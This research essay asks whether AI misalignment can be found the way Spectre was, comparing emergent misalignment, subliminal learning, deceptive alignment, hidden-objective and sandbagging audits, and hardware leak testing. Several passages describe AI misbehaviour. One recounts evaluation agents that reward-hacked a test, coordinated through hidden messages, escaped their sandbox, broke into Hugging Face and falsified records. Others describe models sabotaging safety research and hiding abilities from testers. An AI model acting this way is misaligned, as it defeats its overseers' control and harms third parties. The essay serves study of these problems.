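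Adversarial examples are the closest of the cases here to Spectre. Every network the researchers tried had the weakness, the usual tests could not show it, and the researchers had to ask a different question to find it. But adversarial examples are not misalignment, because although an attacker can exploit a network that mistakes a doctored picture for an ostrich, nothing about the mistake suggests that the network has goals its developers did not intend.

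### Bad code and bad character

Emergent misalignment, which is closer to the subject, occurs when a model learns one narrow bad behaviour and then behaves badly in many unrelated ways. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported it in 2025. Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, explains the work in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

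The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. In each example, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied some with a security hole, without mentioning it. Afterwards, the model sometimes deceived users, gave malicious advice or praised the Nazis in conversations unrelated to code.

Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. When the researchers used the same examples with the security holes removed, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code, say for a class on computer security. The code in that version was still insecure, but the assistant was no longer tricking anyone. Evans thinks weaker models showed the effect much less with this dataset because they may not have understood what was wrong with the behaviour.

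Hardly anyone seems to have expected the result. Evans knows of no theory that predicted it, and neither did the people in a small survey who were told about the experiment but not its outcome. Evans's group made a related discovery while investigating something else. They trained models to answer with bird names that had gone out of use since the 19th century. After only 200 examples, a model began to name the electric telegraph as a recent invention and to express 19th-century views about women.

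GPT-4o was not misaligned in this way before the extra training, so the experiment created the bad behaviour. It also revealed a tendency to generalise from bad code to bad conduct. Some of that tendency seems to exist before the training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations, the intermediate values a network computes as it reads a question, before any narrow fine-tuning. They could partly predict from these activations how well aligned the answers would be after the fine-tuning.

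Some ordinary tests reveal this misalignment, but others can miss it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that affected models can still refuse a direct request for harmful help, so a tester who checked only refusals could pass them. Open-ended questions about power or society easily reveal the problem.

Attempts to remove the misalignment can make it much harder to find. Evans and his colleagues tried mixing the bad examples with many good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and presenting the bad behaviour during training as acceptable in that setting. The models then answered basic questions acceptably, but still misbehaved in contexts that resembled the bad data. One dataset contained normal recipes, except that those with fish or seafood included something poisonous. The model trained on it suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly,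 but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

A tester who had never seen the recipes would have little reason to ask about the sea. This fits the previous section's argument about coverage, although the researchers had planted the cause. Evans still thinks very broad testing might reveal slightly worse behaviour somewhere, which a tester could then investigate.

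Real training can produce the effect too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a model on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it developed unrelated bad behaviours. When researchers had it help with safety research on a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

Evans also describes a case of unintended misalignment that arose outside any experiment. AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which answer every request, to measure what a model could do without safeguards. Some of Anthropic's turned out to have malicious tendencies of their own, beyond a willingness to help with bad requests, and the company had relied on these models internally without knowing this. Finding the misalignment didn't require a new kind of test, but somebody had to ask about the values and attitudes of a model kept for another purpose.

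### A preference passed on in numbers

Developers often make smaller, cheaper models through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher has a fault, the obvious precaution is to remove every example of the fault from its outputs before the student trains on them.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that this precaution can fail. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their method. They instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and then trained a student model on the resulting numbers alone. In the best-known version the animal was an owl, and the researchers filtered out numbers that people might associate with owls. According to the interview with Evans, who also took part in this work, the student then preferred owls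 about 60% of the time.

The effect was strong when teacher and student came from the same base model, but the preference did not transfer between, for example, a GPT model and Meta's Llama. Evans takes this as evidence that the numbers contain no hidden reference to owls, since such a reference would probably have affected a different model too.

A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how a preference can pass between models this way. Suppose its answer to a number question is *a* + *b*, its liking for owls is *b*, and both weights start at 0. Someone makes a teacher by raising *b* to 1. Its liking for owls and its answer to the number question are then both 1. A student also starts with both weights at 0 and trains only on the teacher's answer to the number question. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so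 it raises *a* and *b* equally until they add up to 1. The student ends with *b* at 0.5, half the teacher's liking for owls, though its training never involved owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. Let Δ<sub>T</sub> be the small change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, and Δ<sub>S</sub> the student's first small training step towards the teacher's outputs. If training minimises the squared difference between the outputs, then approximately Δ<sub>S</sub> = *k* *J*<sup>T</sup>*J* Δ<sub>T</sub>, where *k* is a positive number and *J* is the matrix of how strongly each weight affects each output on the training inputs. The dot product of the two changes is then Δ<sub>T</sub> · Δ<sub>S</sub> = *k* |*J* Δ<sub>T</sub>|<sup>2</sup>. This can't be negative, so the student's step never moves it away from the teacher, whatever the training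 data are about. The result requires the same starting weights and small changes, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will transfer strongly.

Later work has complicated the condition that teacher and student must share a starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment on small open models and varied what the teacher and student had in common. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

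| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

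The first four rows are for a family of models called Pythia, and the last is for pairs of Pythia and OLMo models. A shared starting point seems unnecessary, but the effect is usually far weaker without it. Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal can be simple. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%.

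Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. Tang and colleagues obtained the effect while training all the weights, so it doesn't always require LoRA.

Cloud and colleagues reproduced the tendency in tiny networks that recognise handwriting, a kind that Evans says people studied 50 years ago, so it must have existed long before its discovery. Reading the training data would not have revealed it, since the numbers look ordinary, but anyone who suspected a particular preference could check by asking the student its favourite animal. Meltdown was similarly easy to measure for anyone who doubted that a refused read left nothing behind. In the student's case, the doubtful assumption was that a trait can't pass through data that never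 mentions it.

Subliminal learning, like adversarial examples, is a weakness in a process. It could spread misalignment from one model to another, but a fondness for owls is harmless. Evans knows of one related case in models that companies use. Google's Gemini models tended to deny that the year was 2026, and the company's researchers found that the tendency could pass from one Gemini model to another despite filtering. Those two models did not share a base, so he suspects that the filters missed subtle hints in the text.

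### Deceptive alignment, described before anyone saw it

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four colleagues described deceptive alignment, in which a model with goals of its own behaves well during training so that its developers won't change those goals. They reached the idea by reasoning about how training might go wrong, and had no example of it. Experiments from 2024 onwards have shown related behaviour. Evans describes Claude models that pretended to endorse certain behaviour to achieve a goal, and revealed this in their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer.

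This reverses the order of events in the other cases. The language models of 2019 were probably too weak to plan such behaviour, so there was little or nothing to find. By the time stronger models arrived, researchers knew what to look for and could design experiments to test for it. Anders Fogh had the idea behind Meltdown for less than a year before others used it to read kernel memory, but AI researchers had about five years' notice.

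The experiments don't confirm everything in the original idea. Researchers who look for a behaviour that has already been described create conditions in which it can appear, and those conditions may be rare elsewhere. Evans compares the models to a job applicant who feigns enthusiasm for a company, and sees no need to assume a hidden agent behind a model's usual character. Still, ordinary behavioural tests are poor at detecting deceptive alignment, because a deceptively aligned model is by definition one that behaves well when tested. Without the idea, a researcher might have accepted this good behaviour as evidence of alignment.

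### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools such as a command line. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first and blamed an autonomous agent system, but did not know which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

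OpenAI's technical report from August explains how it happened. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit known software flaws and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, but meant to keep them off the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score. They left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, used a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet, and got into Hugging Face with login details that people had exposed online. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

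Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the required proof, but believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They were trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had never built, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer.

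Did anyone need a new concept to recognise this? OpenAI calls it reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, and describes that as a long-standing problem that it had studied a decade earlier. It also lists signs from the preceding weeks:

- In mid-May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in the package store to ask for missing files.
- By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the package store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent use the notes and noticed forbidden internet access.
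- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the package store had crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They made repairs, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents set up a new way to exchange messages.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. When OpenAI later reviewed the agents' written reasoning, it found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the main model. The company also reports that an automatic reviewer it uses in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, though this finding is preliminary and made with hindsight. METR did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier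 signs, which were outside the scope of its investigation.

The agents' cooperation is the strongest argument that people were missing an idea. OpenAI calls this the first known unauthorised attack by a group of agents, and says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the importance of the messages. METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "an absolutely wild incident". If an expert on such risks found it that extraordinary, the people watching the alerts in June had some excuse for not imagining what would follow.

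But existing concepts can explain even an event of extraordinary scale. Before the attack began, staff had seen agents communicate, escape their limits and take over a system, and anyone who read the messages could see that the agents were cheating. Better monitoring and an earlier decision to stop the test would have prevented the breach, and neither required a new theory of misalignment. METR found falsified records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, which is a more troubling sign for future tests. The falsifications it noticed were small trials, intended to fool the scorer rather than human investigators.

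### How many cases resemble Spectre?

| Case | There before? | Had anyone looked? | What revealed it | Would ordinary tests have shown it? | Resembles Spectre? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Yes | Yes, in spam filters | A new question and an optimisation method | No | Closely |
| Emergent misalignment | Only the tendency | Apparently not | An experiment with an unexpected result | Often, once the model existed | Partly |
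| Misaligned helpful-only models | Yes | Apparently not in these models | Questions about the models' values | Yes | No |
| Subliminal learning | Yes, as a tendency | Apparently not | An experiment on filtered data | Not by inspecting the data | Fairly closely |
| Deceptive alignment | Probably not in 2019 | Yes, once the idea existed | Theory, then experiments | Not reliably | No |
| Hugging Face breach | Yes, in training | Yes, but staff did not follow it up | Alerts, logs and written reasoning | Yes | No |

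By this count, two of the six cases resemble Spectre, one partly resembles it, and three do not. The two that fit best involve weaknesses in how networks work or learn. In the two cases where developers found unintended misalignment in models they were using, they needed only familiar kinds of tests or monitoring. In none of the six did a new idea reveal that a widely used model had been seriously misaligned all along despite passing every existing test.

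The result depends largely on which cases are chosen. Adversarial examples and subliminal learning are famous because they surprised people, so a list of famous discoveries will include many that resemble Spectre. If three more incidents of reward hacking replaced adversarial examples, only one case in eight would fit closely. Counting the poisoned recipes separately from emergent misalignment would add a case that ordinary tests miss but whose cause researchers had planted.

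A fairer count would include every serious problem that developers found in their models over a given period, along with what revealed each one. It would still miss the problems nobody has found yet. A similar count for processors in 2015 would have included many ordinary bugs but not the leak from discarded instructions, although the chips already had that flaw.

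## Can a flaw be found by search before anyone has the idea of it?

On a vulnerable Intel chip, an automatic search that starts from random programs can now find Spectre variant 1 in about five minutes, without being given a description of Spectre. The people who run the search still have to write down what a program is allowed to reveal.

### Leakage contracts

A leakage contract specifies what a program may reveal through a side channel when it runs on a processor. The old definition of a correct processor left this out. *Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a tool of the same name to test commercial chips against such contracts.

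A contract lists what an observer may learn from each instruction, such as the address of every memory read, and which kinds of speculation may add to what the observer learns. Under the strictest contract that Oleksenko and colleagues used, an observer may learn the addresses a program accesses and the path it takes through its code in its official execution, but nothing from speculative work that the processor discards.

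Suppose the address book has 200 contacts and receives a request for entry 5,000. Suppose also that two copies of the phone's memory differ only in the byte 5,000 places along, which is 84 in one and 75 in the other. Officially, the program reads `count` and refuses the request in both cases, so under the contract the two runs should look alike. A chip with Spectre violates the contract because one run leaves tile 84 in the cache and the other leaves tile 75.

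More formally, a chip complies with a contract if, for every program *P*, every pair of inputs *D* and *D*′ and every initial state *C* of the caches and predictors,

Contract(*P*, *D*) = Contract(*P*, *D*′) ⟹ Attack(*P*, *D*, *C*) = Attack(*P*, *D*′, *C*).

Here Contract gives what an observer may learn, and Attack gives what an attacker can measure. Revizor looks for a case that breaks the rule:

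1. It generates a short random program and many random inputs.
2. It runs them in an emulator (a software imitation of the processor), which records what the contract lets an observer learn. It then groups the inputs that produce identical records.
3. It runs the same program and inputs on the real chip and measures which parts of the nearest cache each run used.
4. If two inputs in one group leave different traces, it swaps their places in the sequence, in case earlier runs had trained the predictors differently. If the difference remains, it reports a violation.

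None of this requires a model of the chip's internals. Revizor compares the chip only with itself.

With the strictest contract, the tool took an average of just under 5 minutes to find variant 1, about 6 minutes for a buffer leak, 8 minutes for a form of Load Value Injection, and 73 minutes for variant 4. These times are short because many different programs trigger each leak, and the tool needs to find only one of them.

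Once Revizor has found a known leak, the researchers change the contract to permit it and search again. If the contract allows reads after a wrongly predicted check, the emulator records tile 84 for one copy of the address book's memory and tile 75 for the other. The two inputs no longer count as alike, so Revizor ignores them and can report other leaks. Oleksenko and colleagues found new versions of variants 1 and 4 this way, in which the time a division takes determines whether a discarded read reaches the cache. They considered these minor because existing defences already blocked them.

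### The AMD flaws of 2025

Early searches were slow, and Oleksenko, Guarnieri and colleagues (2023) write in *Hide and Seek with Spectres* that this had "so far prevented the discovery of new classes of leakage". They made the testing up to 100 times faster. Microsoft's website for the tool, *Revizor*, lists results from that work, including a leak in which Intel and AMD chips transiently read past the end of a piece of text while comparing it with another.

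The largest published testing campaign, described in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025), checked whether data could leak between virtual machines, between programs, and between programs and the kernel. It ran almost 30 million random programs on three Intel and three AMD processors over 88 machine-days. The tool detected all six known types of leak that could appear in the set-up, raised only two false alarms, and found four new leaks.

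AMD calls the two serious ones Transient Scheduler Attacks, or TSA. In the first, the processor uses a short tag to look up a read in its nearest cache. If the tag matches but the cache has no valid data for that read, the processor briefly treats the read as finished and uses the wrong data. One virtual machine can therefore infer another's cached memory, one bit at a time. In the second, the same kind of false completion exposes recent writes, including the kernel's. In the experiments, an attacker could reach back about 32 writes.

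The other two leaks exposed registers that aren't considered sensitive, and AMD decided not to fix them. But the leaks contradicted AMD's published claim that its chips were immune to this type of leak, which Intel had already documented on its own processors.

The search went beyond what its designers expected, because Oleksenko and colleagues still didn't know what caused the leak between virtual machines when they wrote their paper. But they chose where to search, since they built each scenario around at least one known leak. For example, the scenario that exposed the memory of other virtual machines made the attacker write to a page marked read-only. TSA is a new mechanism, but it follows the pattern of Meltdown.

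Researchers and chipmakers can disagree about whether a find is new. The designers of another tool, TREVEX, found a way to inject false floating-point values into AMD chips and reported it as a new issue. AMD replied that the description of a 2021 flaw already covered it.

### Zenbleed and the older kind of test

Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, found a flaw called Zenbleed in AMD's Zen 2 processors in 2023 without using a leakage contract. He also ran random programs, but he ran each one in two versions. The second version had extra instructions that made the processor finish earlier work before continuing. Both versions should have produced the same official results.

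Zen 2 processors could make a mistake when undoing a discarded instruction that clears the upper part of a register. The register then held data left over from other work, possibly another program's. Because programs can read that register directly, an attacker did not need to time the cache.

Engineers had always tested whether processors correctly undo discarded work, and Zenbleed was a case where one failed to. To find it, Ormandy needed a better way to compare results and a way to steer the random programs towards unusual events inside the chip, neither of which depended on the idea behind Spectre.

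### Could such a tool have existed before 2018?

Oleksenko and colleagues say that flaws like Spectre lasted so long because people lacked tools for finding them systematically. It is unclear whether anyone could have built Revizor earlier, because the leakage contract it tests against may already contain the idea that people lacked.

Most of what such a search needs existed by 2010. Chip makers had long used random test programs, and by 2005 researchers could measure which parts of a cache a program had used. Cryptographers already followed a rule close to the strictest contract, which was that secrets must not influence the addresses their code uses. Someone in 2010 could have tested whether the rule also held on Intel's chips by comparing cache traces for inputs that should have produced the same trace, and could have found Spectre this way without having thought of it first.

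The contract turns a belief about processors into a claim that a machine can test, without having to describe the flaw. Before 2018, hardly anyone would have spent months building a tool to test that claim, because people would have expected every test to pass.

This answer gives Revizor too much credit in one way, because its designers knew about Spectre and used that knowledge in the design. The tool runs inputs in sequence so that earlier ones train the predictors for later ones, and it lengthens its programs until they include instruction combinations likely to cause speculation. A tester in 2010 might have left out either step and found nothing. The 2021 version also could not have found Meltdown, because it avoided page faults. Guided by the attacks they already knew, researchers later added scenarios with deliberate faults.

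Other tools also depend on past discoveries. De Faveri Tron, Isemann and colleagues warn in *Phantom Trails* that tools which search from templates of known flaws risk overfitting, or becoming good at finding only flaws that resemble the templates. Their own tool needs no templates, but it works on a chip's design, not a finished chip. It found every Spectre and Meltdown variant known on BOOM, an open-source processor, within 24 hours, and also found a new variant in which an attacker trains a nearby instruction to cause a wrong prediction.

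*Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit in tools that check software for leaks. These tools have fixed lists of speculation mechanisms built in, and new attacks keep revealing mechanisms missing from the lists. The paper makes the lists easier to extend, but someone still has to discover what to add.

A contract can also be too weak. CHERI is a processor design in which every pointer carries its own limits and permissions, and one contract for it requires discarded instructions to stay within memory the program may access. *SCHERI* (Song, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a chip can satisfy that contract and still leak a program's own secret key, because the program is allowed to read the key. A search for violations of this contract would never report the leak.

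### Blind audits of AI models

A tester could write a rule similar to a leakage contract for the software adviser described earlier. If two products are equally good, the model's choice should not depend on which one gives AI systems more access to data. A program could then generate thousands of pairs of prompts that differ only in which product gives more access, and check whether the model's choice changes. But the tester must already have thought of the bias to write this rule. A general rule that nothing irrelevant may affect an answer is of little use until someone decides what is relevant to each question.

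AI researchers have practised audits, in which people examine a model for anything that seems wrong. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. The teams didn't know what the objective was or how the model had acquired it.

The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues invented a set of flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on documents that described the flaws. They then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, so it appeared to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, even by exploiting their flaws.

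The three teams with the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. The successful teams provoked odd behaviour, searched the training data and looked inside the model, and these methods worked better together. For example, a strange answer about chocolate gives a team something to search for in the data, and a document about reward models explains the answer.

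One test with four teams can't show how much the access mattered, since the teams also differed in skill and approach. But the result is what one would expect if strange outputs are hard to interpret without evidence of their cause.

AI agents have since tried the same task. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) reports that an agent working alone identified the hidden objective in 10% to 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. A different agent, given a description of a suspected behaviour, wrote tests that distinguished models with the behaviour from normal ones 88% of the time. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that agents do much better when someone supplies the hypothesis.

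*AuditBench* (2026) tests audits on a wider set of targets, 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours and have learned not to admit it when asked directly. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on documents about the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it, and extra training against confession made auditing harder still. The main target in the earlier audits had learned from documents, so their success rates may overstate how well audits would work on other models.

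Human auditors can also fail when they know what to look for. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to hide their abilities, a behaviour called sandbagging, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Some of the models imitated a weaker model so well that tests based only on their answers failed to detect them.

### Why a planted objective is easier to find

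The teams in the 2025 audit knew that the organisers had probably planted something, so they had a reason to continue when a search turned up nothing. The Graz researchers had no comparable reason to look for Meltdown until the autumn of 2017. A developer who audits a new model may be looking for something that isn't there, and has to decide when to stop.

Somebody also thought of the planted objective, described it in words and checked that it affected the model's behaviour, so it is a kind of misalignment that people can recognise. The organisers can confirm a correct answer, but an auditor who suspects an objective that nobody planted has no one to ask, and may have found only one part of a messier set of habits. The training data in this audit even contained documents that pointed to the answer.

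Some real problems might still be easier to find than planted ones. Misaligned behaviour that arises by accident may be widespread and undisguised, as with the helpful-only models at Anthropic, whereas audit organisers often train a model to conceal its objective. A success rate on planted objectives measures how well auditors find that kind of target, not how many unknown problems they would find in an ordinary model.

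### Looking inside without a hypothesis

Researchers usually measure a model's internals to answer a specific question, such as whether its activations differ when it lies. They can train a sparse autoencoder without such a question. It is a second, simpler network that learns to represent the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large collection. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, but work out what each one represents afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

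In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used this method to extract up to 34 million features from a version of Claude. Some of these features responded to deception, flattery or security holes in code. In the audit by Marks and colleagues, sparse autoencoders helped teams connect the model's odd answers to what it had learned about reward models.

This comes closer than any list of test questions to finding a flaw before anyone has the idea of it, because a feature could represent something no tester has considered. But a person or another model still has to pick that feature out of millions and recognise that it matters. Researchers usually do this by searching for features related to a known worry, or by looking at which features are active during behaviour that already seems strange. A feature that represents "products that give AI systems more access" would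 look harmless to anyone who hadn't thought about biased recommendations.

The method also misses things. Templeton and colleagues noted that the model could name every London borough, but their largest collection of features covered only about 60% of them. They could calculate that figure because they had a list of boroughs, and nobody has a list of a model's possible objectives to check against.

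### Misalignment as a bug

Chip makers also use coverage-driven verification to deal with failures they can't list in advance. Engineers describe the range of situations a product may face, generate random tests across that range, and record which combinations the tests have reached. Developers of self-driving vehicles use the method too. For the software adviser, the range might include the customer's industry, the price and quality of each product, and how much data access each one needs. Testers could then see from the record that few tests had involved a tie, even if nobody suspected a bias.

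From this point of view, much misalignment is an ordinary bug, often in the specification. The system does what its developers asked for, but they left out a requirement because they hadn't thought of the situation. In Pittsburgh in 2019, a delivery robot stopped at the edge of a road and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting off the crossing. A rule against moving into people would not have helped, because the robot wasn't moving. The missing requirement is obvious once someone has seen this happen, and random tests with many kinds of pedestrian might have exposed it earlier.

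Such tests still need a checker that can detect a bad result. A simulation might include the wheelchair and record a pass because nothing collided. Random testing had the same difficulty with Meltdown.

When new tests stop finding bugs, engineers normally consider whether the product has become safe enough or the new tests are too similar to earlier ones. A capable AI model may also have learned to recognise tests. Developers can look for this by testing saved copies from earlier in training. If the model gradually learned to behave better in tests than elsewhere, the difference might be small in the earliest copies and grow in later ones. But testers can measure that difference only if they have some situations that the model doesn't recognise as tests.

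### Have AI systems found a new class of flaw?

In 2026, AI systems became very good at finding software flaws that people had missed. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* describes how Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations after it found thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers. One of the flaws, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

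Another flaw had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic, reports that random-testing tools had run the faulty code 5 million times without triggering the flaw, and that Mythos found it by reasoning about what the code meant. Such reasoning overcomes the limit of random testing that Yudkowsky described.

A flaw that went unnoticed for years may still be of a known kind, though. The Standard's *AI unearths critical 'Java4Shell' flaw in hours* reports that researchers at the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber to find a serious flaw in Java in one hour. The flaw lets an attacker write beyond the end of a block of memory, a kind of mistake programmers have known about for decades. It is in a feature that speeds up Java on certain Intel and AMD processors, not in the chips themselves.

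A flaw found in cryptography might be a better candidate. *Anthropic's Mythos Found a Cryptographic Flaw Human Experts Missed for Two Years* (Park, 2026) reports that Mythos took 60 hours to find a structural weakness in a proposed encryption standard. If cryptographers confirm that Mythos used a new method of attack, it would have done more than find a known kind of mistake in a new place.

AI agents can also find flaws they weren't looking for. According to UA.News' *AI finds longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, a researcher at the security company Wiz asked an agent whether a known weakness in WordPress also worked against Drupal, another system for running websites. After eight hours the agent reported that it didn't, but that it had found a flaw in PHP, the programming language both systems are written in. The researcher at first thought the agent was mistaken, but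 the flaw was real and had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. The search was evidently broad enough to go beyond the agent's instructions, though the flaw it found was again in software.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published case of an AI system discovering a new class of processor flaw. The case closest to hardware is an attack on Apple's M5 chip that Calif developed with help from Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *First Apple M5 memory exploit discovered using Anthropic AI* reports that the attack gets past a memory protection built into the chip and gives an ordinary user full control of the computer. The few technical details available don't establish that the processor itself is flawed, let alone that the flaw belongs to a new class.

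Flaws in processors are harder for these systems to find, partly because manufacturers keep their designs secret. *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, an article from Arteris, which sells chip-design technology, compares 395 million public code repositories on GitHub with fewer than 900 designs in an archive of open hardware. A model therefore has far less hardware than software to learn from, and it usually has to experiment on a commercial chip from the outside, as Horn did.

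Agents have begun to do such experiments. In *ProcReverser*, Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a group of agents that plan a measurement, write the program for it, run the program on a processor and interpret the results. On a commercial RISC-V chip, the agents gave the right answer in 81.3% of attempts at the 16 questions whose answers the researchers could check. Such agents could save human researchers months of work, but all 26 questions in the full set were based on conditions that known Spectre attacks need.

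Lyu and colleagues also noticed that an agent would sometimes settle on one explanation of its data and overlook the control experiment that could rule out another. They added a step that makes the agents register competing explanations before measuring anything, and sends them back if the results don't distinguish between those explanations. Fogh needed a check of this kind for his failed Meltdown test in July 2017, because the zeros he got had more than one possible explanation.

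## Where do processors and AI models differ too much for the comparison?

Meltdown did no harm on a vulnerable chip until somebody wrote a program to exploit it. A misaligned model can do harm without an attacker, because its goals affect what it does in ordinary use. This difference gives some reason for optimism, since bad behavior leaves evidence.

### Evidence from everyday use

If a model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 conversations, a tester who reads 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. But in a million user conversations it will happen about 100 times, and some of the affected users will probably complain. Ordinary use never exposed Meltdown this way, however many people owned the chips, because users don't time their caches.

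Barnett and colleagues rely heavily on this kind of evidence. They point out that millions of people use AI models every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. They compare the idea that today's models only pretend to be friendly to the idea that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison people. Without specific evidence, they find both implausible.

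The cookie example works because people know from long experience that colleagues almost never poison anyone. People have only a few years' experience with AI models, and developers keep making more capable ones. A commenter on *why we mostly don't need to worry about AI*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that weak systems fail safely only because they are weak, just as an angry kitten won't kill anyone but an angry tiger might. Good behaviour by a model that couldn't seize power is therefore limited evidence of how a model that could seize power would behave.

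Evidence also helps only if somebody examines it. The software adviser imagined earlier would leave proof of its bias in thousands of recommendations, but nobody would notice until someone counted which option it chose in ties. OpenAI's agents left messages and logs for weeks before the Hugging Face breach. This difference is therefore a reason for optimism about misbehaviour that a user would recognise, but it gives little reassurance about a bias that always looks like a reasonable answer.

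### Systems that tolerate mistakes

The same post, *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment* (Farah, 2023), argues that people should not apply ideas from computer security to AI at all. Farah no longer endorses this version, but the post sets out the objection at length, drawing much of it from Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who had replied to Yudkowsky earlier that year.

Pope's case rests on how much rough treatment a neural network can take:

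- Researchers can swap two neighbouring layers of a network, and it performs almost as well.
- They can record how fine-tuning for a task changed a model's weights, then add that change to a model to improve it at the task or subtract it to make it worse.
- They can join parts of different models without retraining them.
- They can double a model's size or its training data without adjusting anything else, and training usually still works.

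Swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol would produce nonsense at best and a serious security hole at worst. Pope concludes that machine learning is as strange as quantum mechanics, and that intuitions from other fields will mislead people about it.

A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had compared rockets to the problem of giving an AI the right goals, which is separate from making it capable. A rocket won't reach the moon if someone doubles one of the values used to steer it. Pope's examples mostly show that a network stays good at its tasks, which it could do while pursuing the wrong goal.

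Processors tolerate mistakes too, and Spectre exploits the way they recover from wrong guesses. Tolerance may even make a flaw harder to notice, because engineers would have closely investigated wrong guesses that crashed programs. Pope's examples are therefore a good reason to think that small errors in training won't ruin a model, but they don't show that the model has no hidden flaw.

Pope is more persuasive about adversarial inputs, which people design to make a model misbehave. He points out that enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make any person act badly, and nobody concludes from this that everyone has bad values. He would judge a person or a model by whether they try to avoid such situations. If he is right, adversarial examples, the AI discovery that most resembles Spectre, are weak evidence of misalignment.

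### Is there an opponent?

Pope also argues that security engineers face adversaries who adapt, while people who train models do not. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers study it and find ways around it. A training method that produces good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because gradient descent does not adapt to defeat it.

This is right about training, but Pope accepts that it stops being true once training has produced a misaligned model. He agreed with a critic that such a model would be "thinking back", and that developers would then need to think like security engineers. But developers may not know when training has produced such a model.

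The most worrying difference from processors is that an AI model might work against the people testing it. A chip can't behave differently for a tester, but a capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. This kind of pretence worked well for some of the models in the sandbagging audit.

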